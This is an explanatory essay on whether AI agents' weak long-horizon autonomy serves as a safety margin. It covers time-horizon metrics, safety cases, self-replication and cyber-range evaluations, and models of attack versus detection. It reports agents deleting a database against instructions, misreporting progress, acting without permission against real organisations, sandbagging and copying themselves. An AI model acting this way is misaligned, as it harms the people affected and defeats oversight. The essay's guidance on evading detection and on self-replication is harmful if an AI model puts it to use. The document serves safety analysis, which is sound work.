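# Weak long-horizon autonomy as a safety margin for capable AI systems

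## Long tasks, agents and how their reliability is measured

An AI system has weak long-horizon autonomy if it is poor at finishing long tasks without human help, even if it does short ones well. Developers and assessors of advanced AI models have at times treated this weakness as a safety margin. They reason that some serious harms take many steps to cause, and that a system which loses its plan partway through will not complete those steps, however much it knows. This argument depends on measurements of how reliably AI systems finish long tasks, and people often misread the best known of these, the time horizon.

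### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that continues a given text. On its own it can answer a question, but it cannot open a file or find out whether its answer worked. It becomes an agent when ordinary software, called a scaffold or harness, runs it in a loop with tools. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. The model replies with a request to use one. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Each round is a step, and the loop ends when the model replies that it has finished or has used up its allowance of time or text.

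Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a small software repair that illustrates the loop. A login page lets people in when they leave the password field empty. A run on this task might begin with the model asking for the files that hold the login code, which the scaffold returns. The code skips the password check when there is no text to compare, so the model edits it to reject an empty password, then runs the tests. The test for an empty password passes, but the test for a null password, where the form sends no value at all, fails with an error because the edit tries to measure the length of something that does not exist. The model corrects the line and runs the tests again, and both pass.

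That run took five steps and included one error and one recovery, which means noticing an error and undoing its effects so that the task still succeeds. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including every request, result and piece of written reasoning. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent finishes. For example, a flight-booking agent may say it booked a flight when there is no booking in the airline's database. Graders of the login repair would therefore run the tests themselves and check the security log for a blocked attempt.

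*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) formalises the same ideas. It writes a trajectory as x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, …, x_T, where each x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, each a is an action and each o is what the agent observes as a result. A task has a goal, conditions that must stay true, a set of authorised actions and a budget. For the login repair, the goal is to close the hole, and one condition is that people with the right password can still get in. An agent that deleted the failing test would get a clean test report without repairing anything.

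Any reliability figure measures a model and its scaffold together. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, saw this when it moved its evaluations to a new software platform. Of the five models it compared on the same tasks, two (OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3) scored significantly higher on the old platform.

### What makes a task long

The login repair is a short task because its steps depend little on earlier ones. An agent that forgot its first edit could reread the file and recover in one step. Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon when its result depends on retaining information over many rounds, keeping later actions consistent with the earlier ones they build on, and repairing mistakes along the way.

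*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes its measurements, distinguishes a long task from a collection of short ones. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where every fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

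Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company that shows how such dependence can make an agent fail. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository over the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged in to the chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. The agent failed because it never checked its false belief that Alex had received the question, although no single step looks like a familiar kind of model error.

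This run is long by some measures and short by others. It had 98 actions and took 22 minutes, but it changed the outside world only twice, by renaming the account and by sending the message. Researchers use at least three measures of length. The number of steps, or the amount of text, is a poor guide to difficulty. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, runs pass 20 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) although each decision is simple. Clock time depends on the speed of the computers, and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, fixes it at up to eight hours. Human working time is the time a skilled person would need for the same job, so it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. Steps and clock time increase when an agent keeps failing, so a long trajectory is often a sign that something went wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that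 such an agent can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty.

### METR's time horizon

METR's measure is based on human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the three-stage method.

METR began with 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each self-contained and automatically scored. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person about three seconds, and debugging the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Converting data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs about thirty times faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours. To get these lengths, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to make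 timed attempts at the tasks, and collected more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to rely on their own estimates.

Next they ran each agent about eight times on every task (METR now does six runs) and marked each run as a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, they set the pass mark at human performance.

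Finally they fitted a curve for each agent, relating its chance of success to the length of the task. The formula is

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where t is the task's length in human time, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and h and β are the two values fitted to that agent's results. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The number β says how steeply success falls off on either side. For the 80% horizon one looks for the length at which p is 0.8, which works out at h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A β of about 0.86 gives a factor of five, and with it an agent whose 50% horizon is two hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes and a 23% chance on an eight-hour task.

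Nguyen and Fithian's review *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines an agent's q-horizon as the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which the agent succeeds with probability q. The longest 50% horizon has grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to around twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

Twelve hours here describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works or when it breaks down. In a list of common misreadings published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors defines the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AIs can replace at a 50% success rate. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes. An agent may also run all night on a task far beyond its horizon and make no progress.

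The horizon also applies only to tasks like those in the suite. The human testers had no prior context for each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, and people who know a project work much faster. Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own coding jobs and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Agents did worse on those jobs than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour task by METR's measure may therefore take an insider a few minutes.

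The horizon estimates are also rough. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. The enlarged suite behind that estimate has 228 tasks, of which 31 are eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Nguyen and Fithian find that a typical task has about four human attempts and that 29% of tasks have an expert's guess instead of a measured time. They also find that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

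Some of the measurement choices make agents look weaker than they are. The engineer who writes the blog emptysqua.re points out that people had to finish within eight hours and that METR counted only those who succeeded, while the models had no time limit. Of 558 human attempts, 286 succeeded, so a lot of data is missing on the longer tasks. The METR author replies that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but he grants that counting their failures would raise the estimated task lengths. When ErnestScribbler (2026) counted them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The doubling time of the best horizon changed by less than a tenth in every version of that analysis. The trend is therefore much more certain than any single model's horizon, which is a problem for anyone who needs to know whether a particular model is too weak to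 cause a particular harm.

METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success. The same author estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones, because a benchmark with 2% broken tasks would put every model's 99% horizon at zero. METR has also warned since May 2026 that its suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### Scoring repeated runs

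An agent can succeed at a task on one try and fail on the next, because a model picks its words partly at random. Evaluators therefore run each task several times. They can then report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service work, where getting a refund right most of the time is not good enough.

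Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 70% of the time and each try is independent of the others. Someone who can retry without penalty and recognise a success has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.3⁵) of getting at least one in five tries, but if five jobs all have to go right, the chance is only 17% (0.7⁵).

In practice, evaluators run each task a few times and estimate both scores by counting. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate for "all k" is the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k from all n. With four successes in six runs and k = 2, that is 6/15, or 40%. For "at least one", they subtract the share of pairs in which both runs failed, 1/15, from 1, which gives 93%. They then average each score over all the tasks.

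The averaging matters because agents with the same overall success rate of 50% can behave very differently. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Assuming it succeeds half the time on each task in that last third, in five tries it would succeed at least once on 66% of all the tasks and every time on 34%. For an agent with an even chance on every task, the figures would be 97% and 3%. Repetition helps far less when the failures are concentrated in tasks the agent cannot do at all.

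### Short problems and a day's work

An AI agent that excels at half-hour problems may still do poorly on a day-long project, which one would not expect of a human engineer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of how the company's own researchers use agents, estimates that in October 2026 agents completed alone 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves a finished model to its users.

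Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The models did much better at coding, where a computer can check the answer. So the same system can solve a short, checkable problem faster than a skilled professional and still fail, more often than not, at a day's worth of that professional's work.

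## The argument that weak autonomy keeps capable models safe

In engineering, a safety margin is the difference between the load a structure can carry and the load people put on it. If a bridge can hold 50 tonnes and the heaviest lorry that crosses it weighs 20, the margin is 30 tonnes. For an AI system, the safety margin is the gap between the autonomy a harm requires and the autonomy the system has. Suppose a harm would take a skilled person a month, or 160 working hours, to cause, and the best agent has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. Causing the harm is then a task about thirteen times as long as the agent's time horizon.

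The comparison with a bridge fails in some respects. Engineers chose how strong to make the bridge, tested the steel and posted a weight limit. Nobody chose how much autonomy an agent needs to break into a hospital's network. That depends on the hospital's defenses and on which attack tools are in circulation, so it can fall while the model stays the same. Meanwhile, agents' autonomy rises with each new model. A bridge carrying less than its limit also almost always stays up, whereas an agent sometimes finishes a task far beyond its horizon. With METR's formula and the β of 0.86 from the earlier example, an agent with a 12-hour horizon has about a 10% chance on a 160-hour task, though that calculation extends the curve well past the range in which METR trusts its measurements.

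### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

A developer can use a safety case to set out its reliance on a safety margin. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The developer must argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them. In the paper's illustration, "safe enough" means that the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people is below one in ten million per year.

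Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four categories, which they explain by asking how one could know that a robber will not steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant who cannot walk, so the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it.
- **Control:** the robber could steal the diamond but is in jail. For an AI system, the jail is a set of safeguards such as monitoring and isolation.
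- **Trustworthiness:** the robber is free and able to steal the diamond, but firmly committed to obeying the law.
- **Deference:** the owner hires a security firm and takes the manager's word that the diamond is safe. The AI equivalent of the manager is an AI adviser whose judgement people have good reason to trust.

Weak autonomy belongs under inability. Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to hold even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction on it, which gives a practical way to tell the categories apart. If an agent stops after fifty steps because its scaffold cuts it off, that is a safeguard, which anyone can remove by running the model in a different scaffold. If the agent refuses to attack a network, the developer is relying on trustworthiness. Only an agent that tries to carry out the attack and loses track of the task is unable. A model might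 also do badly in a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and an evaluator could mistake this for inability.

Clymer and colleagues ask for several kinds of evidence to rule out hidden ability. A red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm with the system, first identifies strategies that a user or the AI system itself might follow. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that any model able to carry out the real strategy could also do. The developer must show that the model fails these tasks even after extra training on human demonstrations, and that this training is good enough to bring out any ability the model has. The model must also keep failing as people modify it or as it learns while in use. Finally, the red team must be about as good at finding strategies as real attackers would be.

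This last requirement is hard to meet because a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffold for a task. Developers therefore need a safety margin for improvements made after release. In their illustration, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of expected gains from better scaffolds and prompts, plus some additional training. Once actual gains exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

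Long tasks make the evidence harder to collect. The proxy tasks that Clymer and colleagues suggest are short, such as setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. A model that cannot do that is very unlikely to run a business that pays for its own computers. Once a model can do all the short pieces, the only remaining evidence of inability is a failure to combine them, which testers can see only by setting long tasks. Those are expensive to build, and human demonstrations of month-long work are even more expensive. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence but weak on scalability, because the argument stops working for very capable systems. They expect that an AI system that can do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, could probably also support and copy itself on the internet.

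### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument on which developers have relied has four premises:

1. Grave harm needs a long, unbroken chain of steps.
2. Present models fail on such chains.
3. Nobody can cheaply repair the failures.
4. Evaluators measure the gap well, and it closes slowly enough for safeguards to replace it.

The argument concludes that a model with dangerous knowledge and skills is safe enough to use now and will remain so until safeguards are ready. Premises 1 to 3 support the claim about the present, and premise 4 extends it into the future. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, with independent doubts about each, can be only 66% sure that all four are true (0.9⁴). Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a system's period of use. A catastrophe might not happen even if the argument is unsound, but an argument with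 a 34% chance of being unsound can't on its own justify the claim that the risk is as low as 0.1%.

A model's failure at long tasks does not prevent grave harms that don't require the model to carry out a long chain of steps. Clymer and colleagues list the example of a terrorist who asks a chatbot for detailed instructions for making a biological weapon. The terrorist does the sustained work, and the model only has to answer. They also list an AI system that earns money and copies itself across the internet, which does need long independent operation. The argument from weak autonomy might therefore hold for the self-copying system but not for the chatbot. Premise 1 is false for any grave harm that a model could cause in a few steps, or with a person linking the steps.

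The claim that models fail on long chains is the easiest to test. Agents would refute it by finishing tasks of the relevant length and type, even occasionally. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time would make a poor employee, but that rate may be enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

Even if models fail, their failures protect people only if they take a lot of money or effort to fix. Repairs include a better scaffold, dividing the task into parts, human help when the agent gets stuck, and simply trying again. An agent with a 16% chance of finishing a month-long plan has an 83% chance of finishing at least once in ten independent tries, as long as a failed try doesn't alert the victim or use up the opportunity. Evidence that a modest amount of retrying or scaffolding turns regular failure into regular success would refute premise 3. Clymer and colleagues point out that a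 developer could watch for better scaffolds and withdraw a model that became dangerous, but only if nobody else had a copy of it.

The part of the argument about time lets a developer replace inability with safeguards as the reason its models are safe. As Clymer and colleagues express the reasoning behind a 2023 Anthropic commitment, AI systems are probably safe if they cannot replicate on their own, or if the developer has secured the models and monitors them closely. This works as long as the safeguards exist before the inability ends. Premise 4 would be false if the best horizon grew faster than developers could build safeguards, or if evaluators could no longer tell how large the gap was. METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours makes the second possibility a present concern.

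### Unreliability as a brake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will transform society over decades, in large part because of a gap between what AI systems can do and what they do reliably. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because its mistakes did no harm. Self-driving cars learned in a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving and so produced better data, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap between capability and reliability has also been a major barrier to useful agents, even for jobs such as booking travel.

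Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to withhold power from systems that make mistakes. If someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible and it tries to steal them, its owner will shut it down and redesign it. A system that misinterprets orders this badly would fail in small matters long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They write that agents trained to pursue a single goal over a long period "will be more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings.

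This argument attributes safety to people refusing to give unreliable systems important work, rather than to the systems' inability to cause harm, so the protection lasts only as long as people keep refusing. It also does little against deliberate misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this in May 2026 in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, writing that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. Against attackers, they rely on stronger defences across society, such as email filters and programs to find and fix software flaws.

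The same newsletter gives some evidence that the weakness is shrinking. Google claimed in May 2026 that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916.92 in fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors objected that the supposedly single prompt was thousands of lines long, that Google had not said how many attempts it took, and that simple operating systems are common student projects, which the agents might have copied. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some kinds of task without getting stuck. This weakens premise 2 for software projects, where an agent can test its work as it goes, but does not settle whether the premise holds for an operation against a defended target.

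### Unreliability as a cost

*Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more explicit version of the argument, in which money limits what agents can do. Each attempt at a task costs money for computing and usually for a person to check the result. When a task is far beyond the agent's horizon, most attempts fail, so the cost per success rises much faster than the length of the task, while the cost of hiring a person rises in proportion to it.

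Stakenborg revised the calculation a day later, after a comment from the philosopher Toby Ord. In the revised model, an agent with a five-hour horizon needs about 20 attempts to complete a one-week task. If a person spends eight hours reviewing each attempt, the task costs around $37,000, compared with $6,000 for a person to do it. Most of that cost is human review, so cheaper computing doesn't reduce it much.

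Stakenborg concludes that agents' unreliability gives safety researchers meaningful time, and estimates that agents will not have a 50% chance of completing a month-long plan until January 2029. The estimate starts from a five-hour horizon in February 2026 and assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon instead, the same calculation gives April 2028.

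Stakenborg explicitly leaves misuse out of the analysis. The costs would deter an attacker much less than they would deter a company. An attacker who can see whether an attack has worked doesn't need the human review, so the cost of the one-week task falls to about $14,000. A government could easily afford to run dozens of agents on week-long parts of a plan, with people connecting the parts.

Stakenborg also says the margin would collapse if AI systems acquired continual learning, the ability to keep learning from a task while doing it. People get better at a long project as they come to understand it, whereas a current model stays the same and works from a growing record of what it has done. Some researchers think this breakthrough is 5 to 20 years away, a range too wide to be much help to a developer deciding when safeguards must be ready.

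### Unreliability as a hazard

Kapoor and Narayanan also treat unreliability as a danger in its own right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, begin with cases such as an agent that deleted a company's live database against instructions and another that bought something without the user's confirmation. Neither harm required a long plan. They tested 15 models, released over two years, on two benchmarks and found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

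They score safety as one minus the product of the chance that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the breach. They keep this score separate from their overall reliability score, because averaging the two would hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. By comparison, the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

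An agent that often loses its plan is less likely to complete a month-long attack but more likely to damage something along the way. Whether this unreliability makes it safer overall depends on how much access people give it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to grant access once the agents had proven reliable, but the company whose database was deleted had given an agent access to it anyway.

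One of the reliability measures also bears directly on inability. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An inability argument requires an agent that fails every time, yet Rabanser and colleagues name consistency as one of the two areas most in need of work. Erratic results make a poor safety margin, because an attacker can keep running the agent until it succeeds.

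## Which harms need a long chain of successful steps

Premise 1 is that a grave harm needs a long, unbroken chain of steps. Whether it does depends on how many steps the AI system must get right by itself. A plan may have hundreds of steps, of which the model must do only a few.

### Harms sorted by what the model must do alone

Deleting data, as with the company's live database, can take a single step. How often this kind of harm happens depends on how many runs people start and how often a run goes wrong. If one run in 10,000 destroys something important, a company that starts 2,000 runs a day should expect it about once a working week. Backups and restricted permissions reduce the damage, but weak autonomy does not.

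In other cases, like that of the terrorist with a chatbot, the chain is long but a person carries out the steps. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a comparison in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who used only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 34% of the AI group would have. Novices also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who consulted it more did better, though this may be because more motivated people ask more questions.

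Working alone, the same generation of models struggled to carry out the full design of a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. For instance, they sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order. A novice at a laboratory bench doesn't need the model to do the whole job, because the novice remembers the earlier steps and comes back with a question or a photograph when something goes wrong.

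Three harms seem to need a model that can keep working without help. The first is self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto outside computers and keeps itself running there, with no owner to restart it when it breaks. The second is sabotage over months, in which an agent inside an organisation repeatedly damages its work and has to keep its story consistent. The third is running a whole research programme, such as one to develop a weapon, which means choosing questions and abandoning bad ones over a long period. The models' failure to design useful AI tests for METR suggests that they are still poor at choosing what to work on.

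Even these harms have versions that need fewer steps. One well-placed flaw in important software may do as much damage as many small ones added over months. If a human directs a research programme, its agents only need to manage a day's work at a time, and a criminal can rent the first computers for a self-copying model. So premise 1 is much weaker for a model with human help than for one acting alone.

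### The rate an employer needs and the rate an attacker needs

An employer pays to find and repair each failure, but an attacker may be content with a 5% success rate. By METR's formula, an agent succeeds that often on tasks whose length is its 50% horizon multiplied by 19^(1/β), where 19 is the odds against success (95 to 5). With the β of 0.86 used earlier, the multiplier is about 31.

An agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would therefore have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours and a 5% horizon of about 370 hours, or nine working weeks. The 370-hour figure extrapolates far beyond the tasks METR has tested, so it only illustrates how much the horizon depends on the required success rate. An assessor who compares the 12-hour horizon with a harm that takes a month is applying an employer's required success rate to an attacker, who may accept a much lower one.

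The choice of target also matters. An attacker who will accept any of 1,000 similar networks, and succeeds at 1% of them, breaks into ten. If the attacker needs one particular network, they have to try it repeatedly, and each failed attempt might be noticed.

### The race between success and detection

Suppose an attacker makes one attempt after another on the same target. Each attempt succeeds with probability p. If an attempt fails, the defenders notice it with probability d and shut the attacker out for good. If they miss it, the attacker tries again from the same position.

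Let S be the chance that success comes before detection. The attacker can succeed at once, with probability p. Or the first attempt fails and nobody notices, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the attacker is back at the start with the same chance S. So

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If defenders notice every failure, d is 1 and S equals p, because the attacker gets only one try. If they never notice, d is 0 and S is 1, because any agent with some chance of success will eventually succeed. The table gives S for values of d in between.

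| Chance that one attempt succeeds (p) | Defenders notice 1% of failures | 10% of failures | 50% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 10% |
| 30% | 98% | 81% | 46% |
| 60% | 99% | 94% | 75% |

An agent that fails 19 times in 20 has an 84% chance of succeeding before a careless defender notices a failure, but the same agent has a 10% chance against an attentive one. The race lasts about 17 attempts on average against the careless defender and about two against the attentive one. With this agent, each side is equally likely to win when the defender notices one failure in 19. For an unreliable agent, halving the share of failures that defenders notice helps the attacker about as much as doubling the agent's success rate, so evaluators cannot determine the size of the safety margin by measuring the model alone.

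The formula assumes that the attacker has unlimited attempts. With a limit of ten, the 84% falls to 39%. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. If an agent averages 5% because it always succeeds against one network in 20 and always fails against the others, its overall chance of success stays at 5%, however poorly the defenders monitor their networks.

In one respect the formula overstates attackers' chances, because it assumes that defenders notice only failed steps. Defenders can also catch an attack that is going well, and a longer chain gives them more chances to do so, but only if someone is monitoring. If each step of a 32-step attack has a 2% chance of raising an alarm that someone acts on, only 52% of attacks get to the end unnoticed. Long sabotage is even more exposed. With a 1% chance of discovery each day, an agent has a 30% chance of lasting 120 working days.

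Those watching for an attack may include the target's own staff and the model's developer. For example, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test in July 2026, when agents in 10 of 122 runs acted without permission against real people and organisations. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Developers can monitor use and ban accounts, but they lose this power with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the best open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. An attacker who waits that long can use roughly the same ability without the developer watching.

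### Tests of self-replication

AISI measures progress towards self-replication with RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks, and has tracked 11 of them across successive models. The tasks cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining computers, copying the model onto them, and staying there. They include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

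That 60% is an average over separate tasks, not the chance of getting through all four stages. A model with an independent 60% chance at each stage would complete the sequence 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The actual results varied by stage, with models doing best at obtaining money and computers and struggling to copy themselves and keep their access. AISI also says the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the actions in sequence without anyone noticing. It had no evidence of a model trying to replicate of its own accord.

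Later tests combined the stages. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, told agents to hack a computer and start a copy of a model there. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, success rose from about 5% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude models have no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen, an open-weight model. The experiment therefore didn't test whether agents could steal weights, which is probably the hardest stage for a closed model with a careful owner.

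An open-weight model does not have this problem. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied small models for Anthropic that might spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, which is a form of weak autonomy. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

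The self-replication tests were simplified and omitted some security steps, according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The tests also did not show a model spreading by itself across real household devices, as Gulf News notes in *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

The race formula needs a change for self-replication, because one success isn't enough. Suppose a copy keeps trying to make more copies until someone notices one of its failures and removes it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure is noticed with probability d, it will make p/((1 − p)d) new copies on average. With a 5% success rate, that is about five copies if people notice 1% of failures and a tenth of a copy if they notice half. The population grows when this average is above one and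 dies out when it is below. Household devices are worrying because they are often poorly secured and few owners look at what their television is sending, so d is probably low. Zhou and Freeman think such a population might take days to double, which would give defenders some time, but there would be no central computer to switch off.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The best public evidence on whole chains comes from cyber ranges, which are networks of computers built for practising attacks. AISI's range *The Last Ones* imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

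In December 2025, AISI reported that models still struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the cyber range *The Last Ones*, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. A real intruder who gets halfway may already have reached something valuable, so counting only finished attacks understates the potential harm.

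A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range, *The Last Ones*, in 6 of 10 attempts a month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also finished a second range, *Cooling Tower*, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Cooling Tower* includes industrial equipment, but the April version had got stuck in the part made up of ordinary computers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished *The Last Ones* in 3 of 10 attempts.

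Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance nearly one time in five. The newer version's success on *Cooling Tower* is a further reason to think the improvement is real. The uncertainty makes little difference to an inability argument, though, because even a model with a 7% success rate would succeed before being noticed 88% of the time against a defender who notices 1% of failures.

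Repeated attempts are also cheap. At the token limit AISI used, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two both open-weight models. At $85 a run, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time would cost about $1,700 per successful attack. The cheaper models are not yet that good. On average, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

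AISI cannot tell from these stalls whether a model lacked the technical skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long plan. If the model lacks only one skill, an attacker can do that step personally or with another tool, and the model may then continue. A range score combines both kinds of failure, so it can make weak autonomy look like a stronger barrier than it is.

### Networks that nobody is defending

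On AISI's ranges, the model starts with network access and faces no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so d is zero in the race. The tests estimate p under these easy conditions but don't measure S for a defended network. Defences would probably also lower p by blocking steps that work on an open network.

AISI concludes from the April results only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once someone has given it access. It does not claim to know whether the model could attack a well-defended one. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some of the successes may overstate the model's ability. AISI plans ranges with monitoring and live responses to intrusion, but as of 26 October 2026 no title on its blog announced results from one.

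The nearest thing to such a result comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks and worked with OpenAI on this evaluation. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, succeeded in 59% of attempts at long, multi-stage attack scenarios and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 27% of attempts. On separate tests of avoiding detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%, respectively. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

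So the model became much better at finishing attacks and hardly better at hiding them. Its weak progress at hiding helps well-watched targets, but less than it seems to. If the scenario results were the success rates against a real target whose defenders notice half of all failures, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being noticed would rise from 43% to 74%. Noticing more failures could not bring that chance back to 43%, because the agent would succeed on its first try 59% of the time. Defenders would have to stop attacks that would otherwise succeed, while they are still under way.

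## Harm done by agents that were still unreliable

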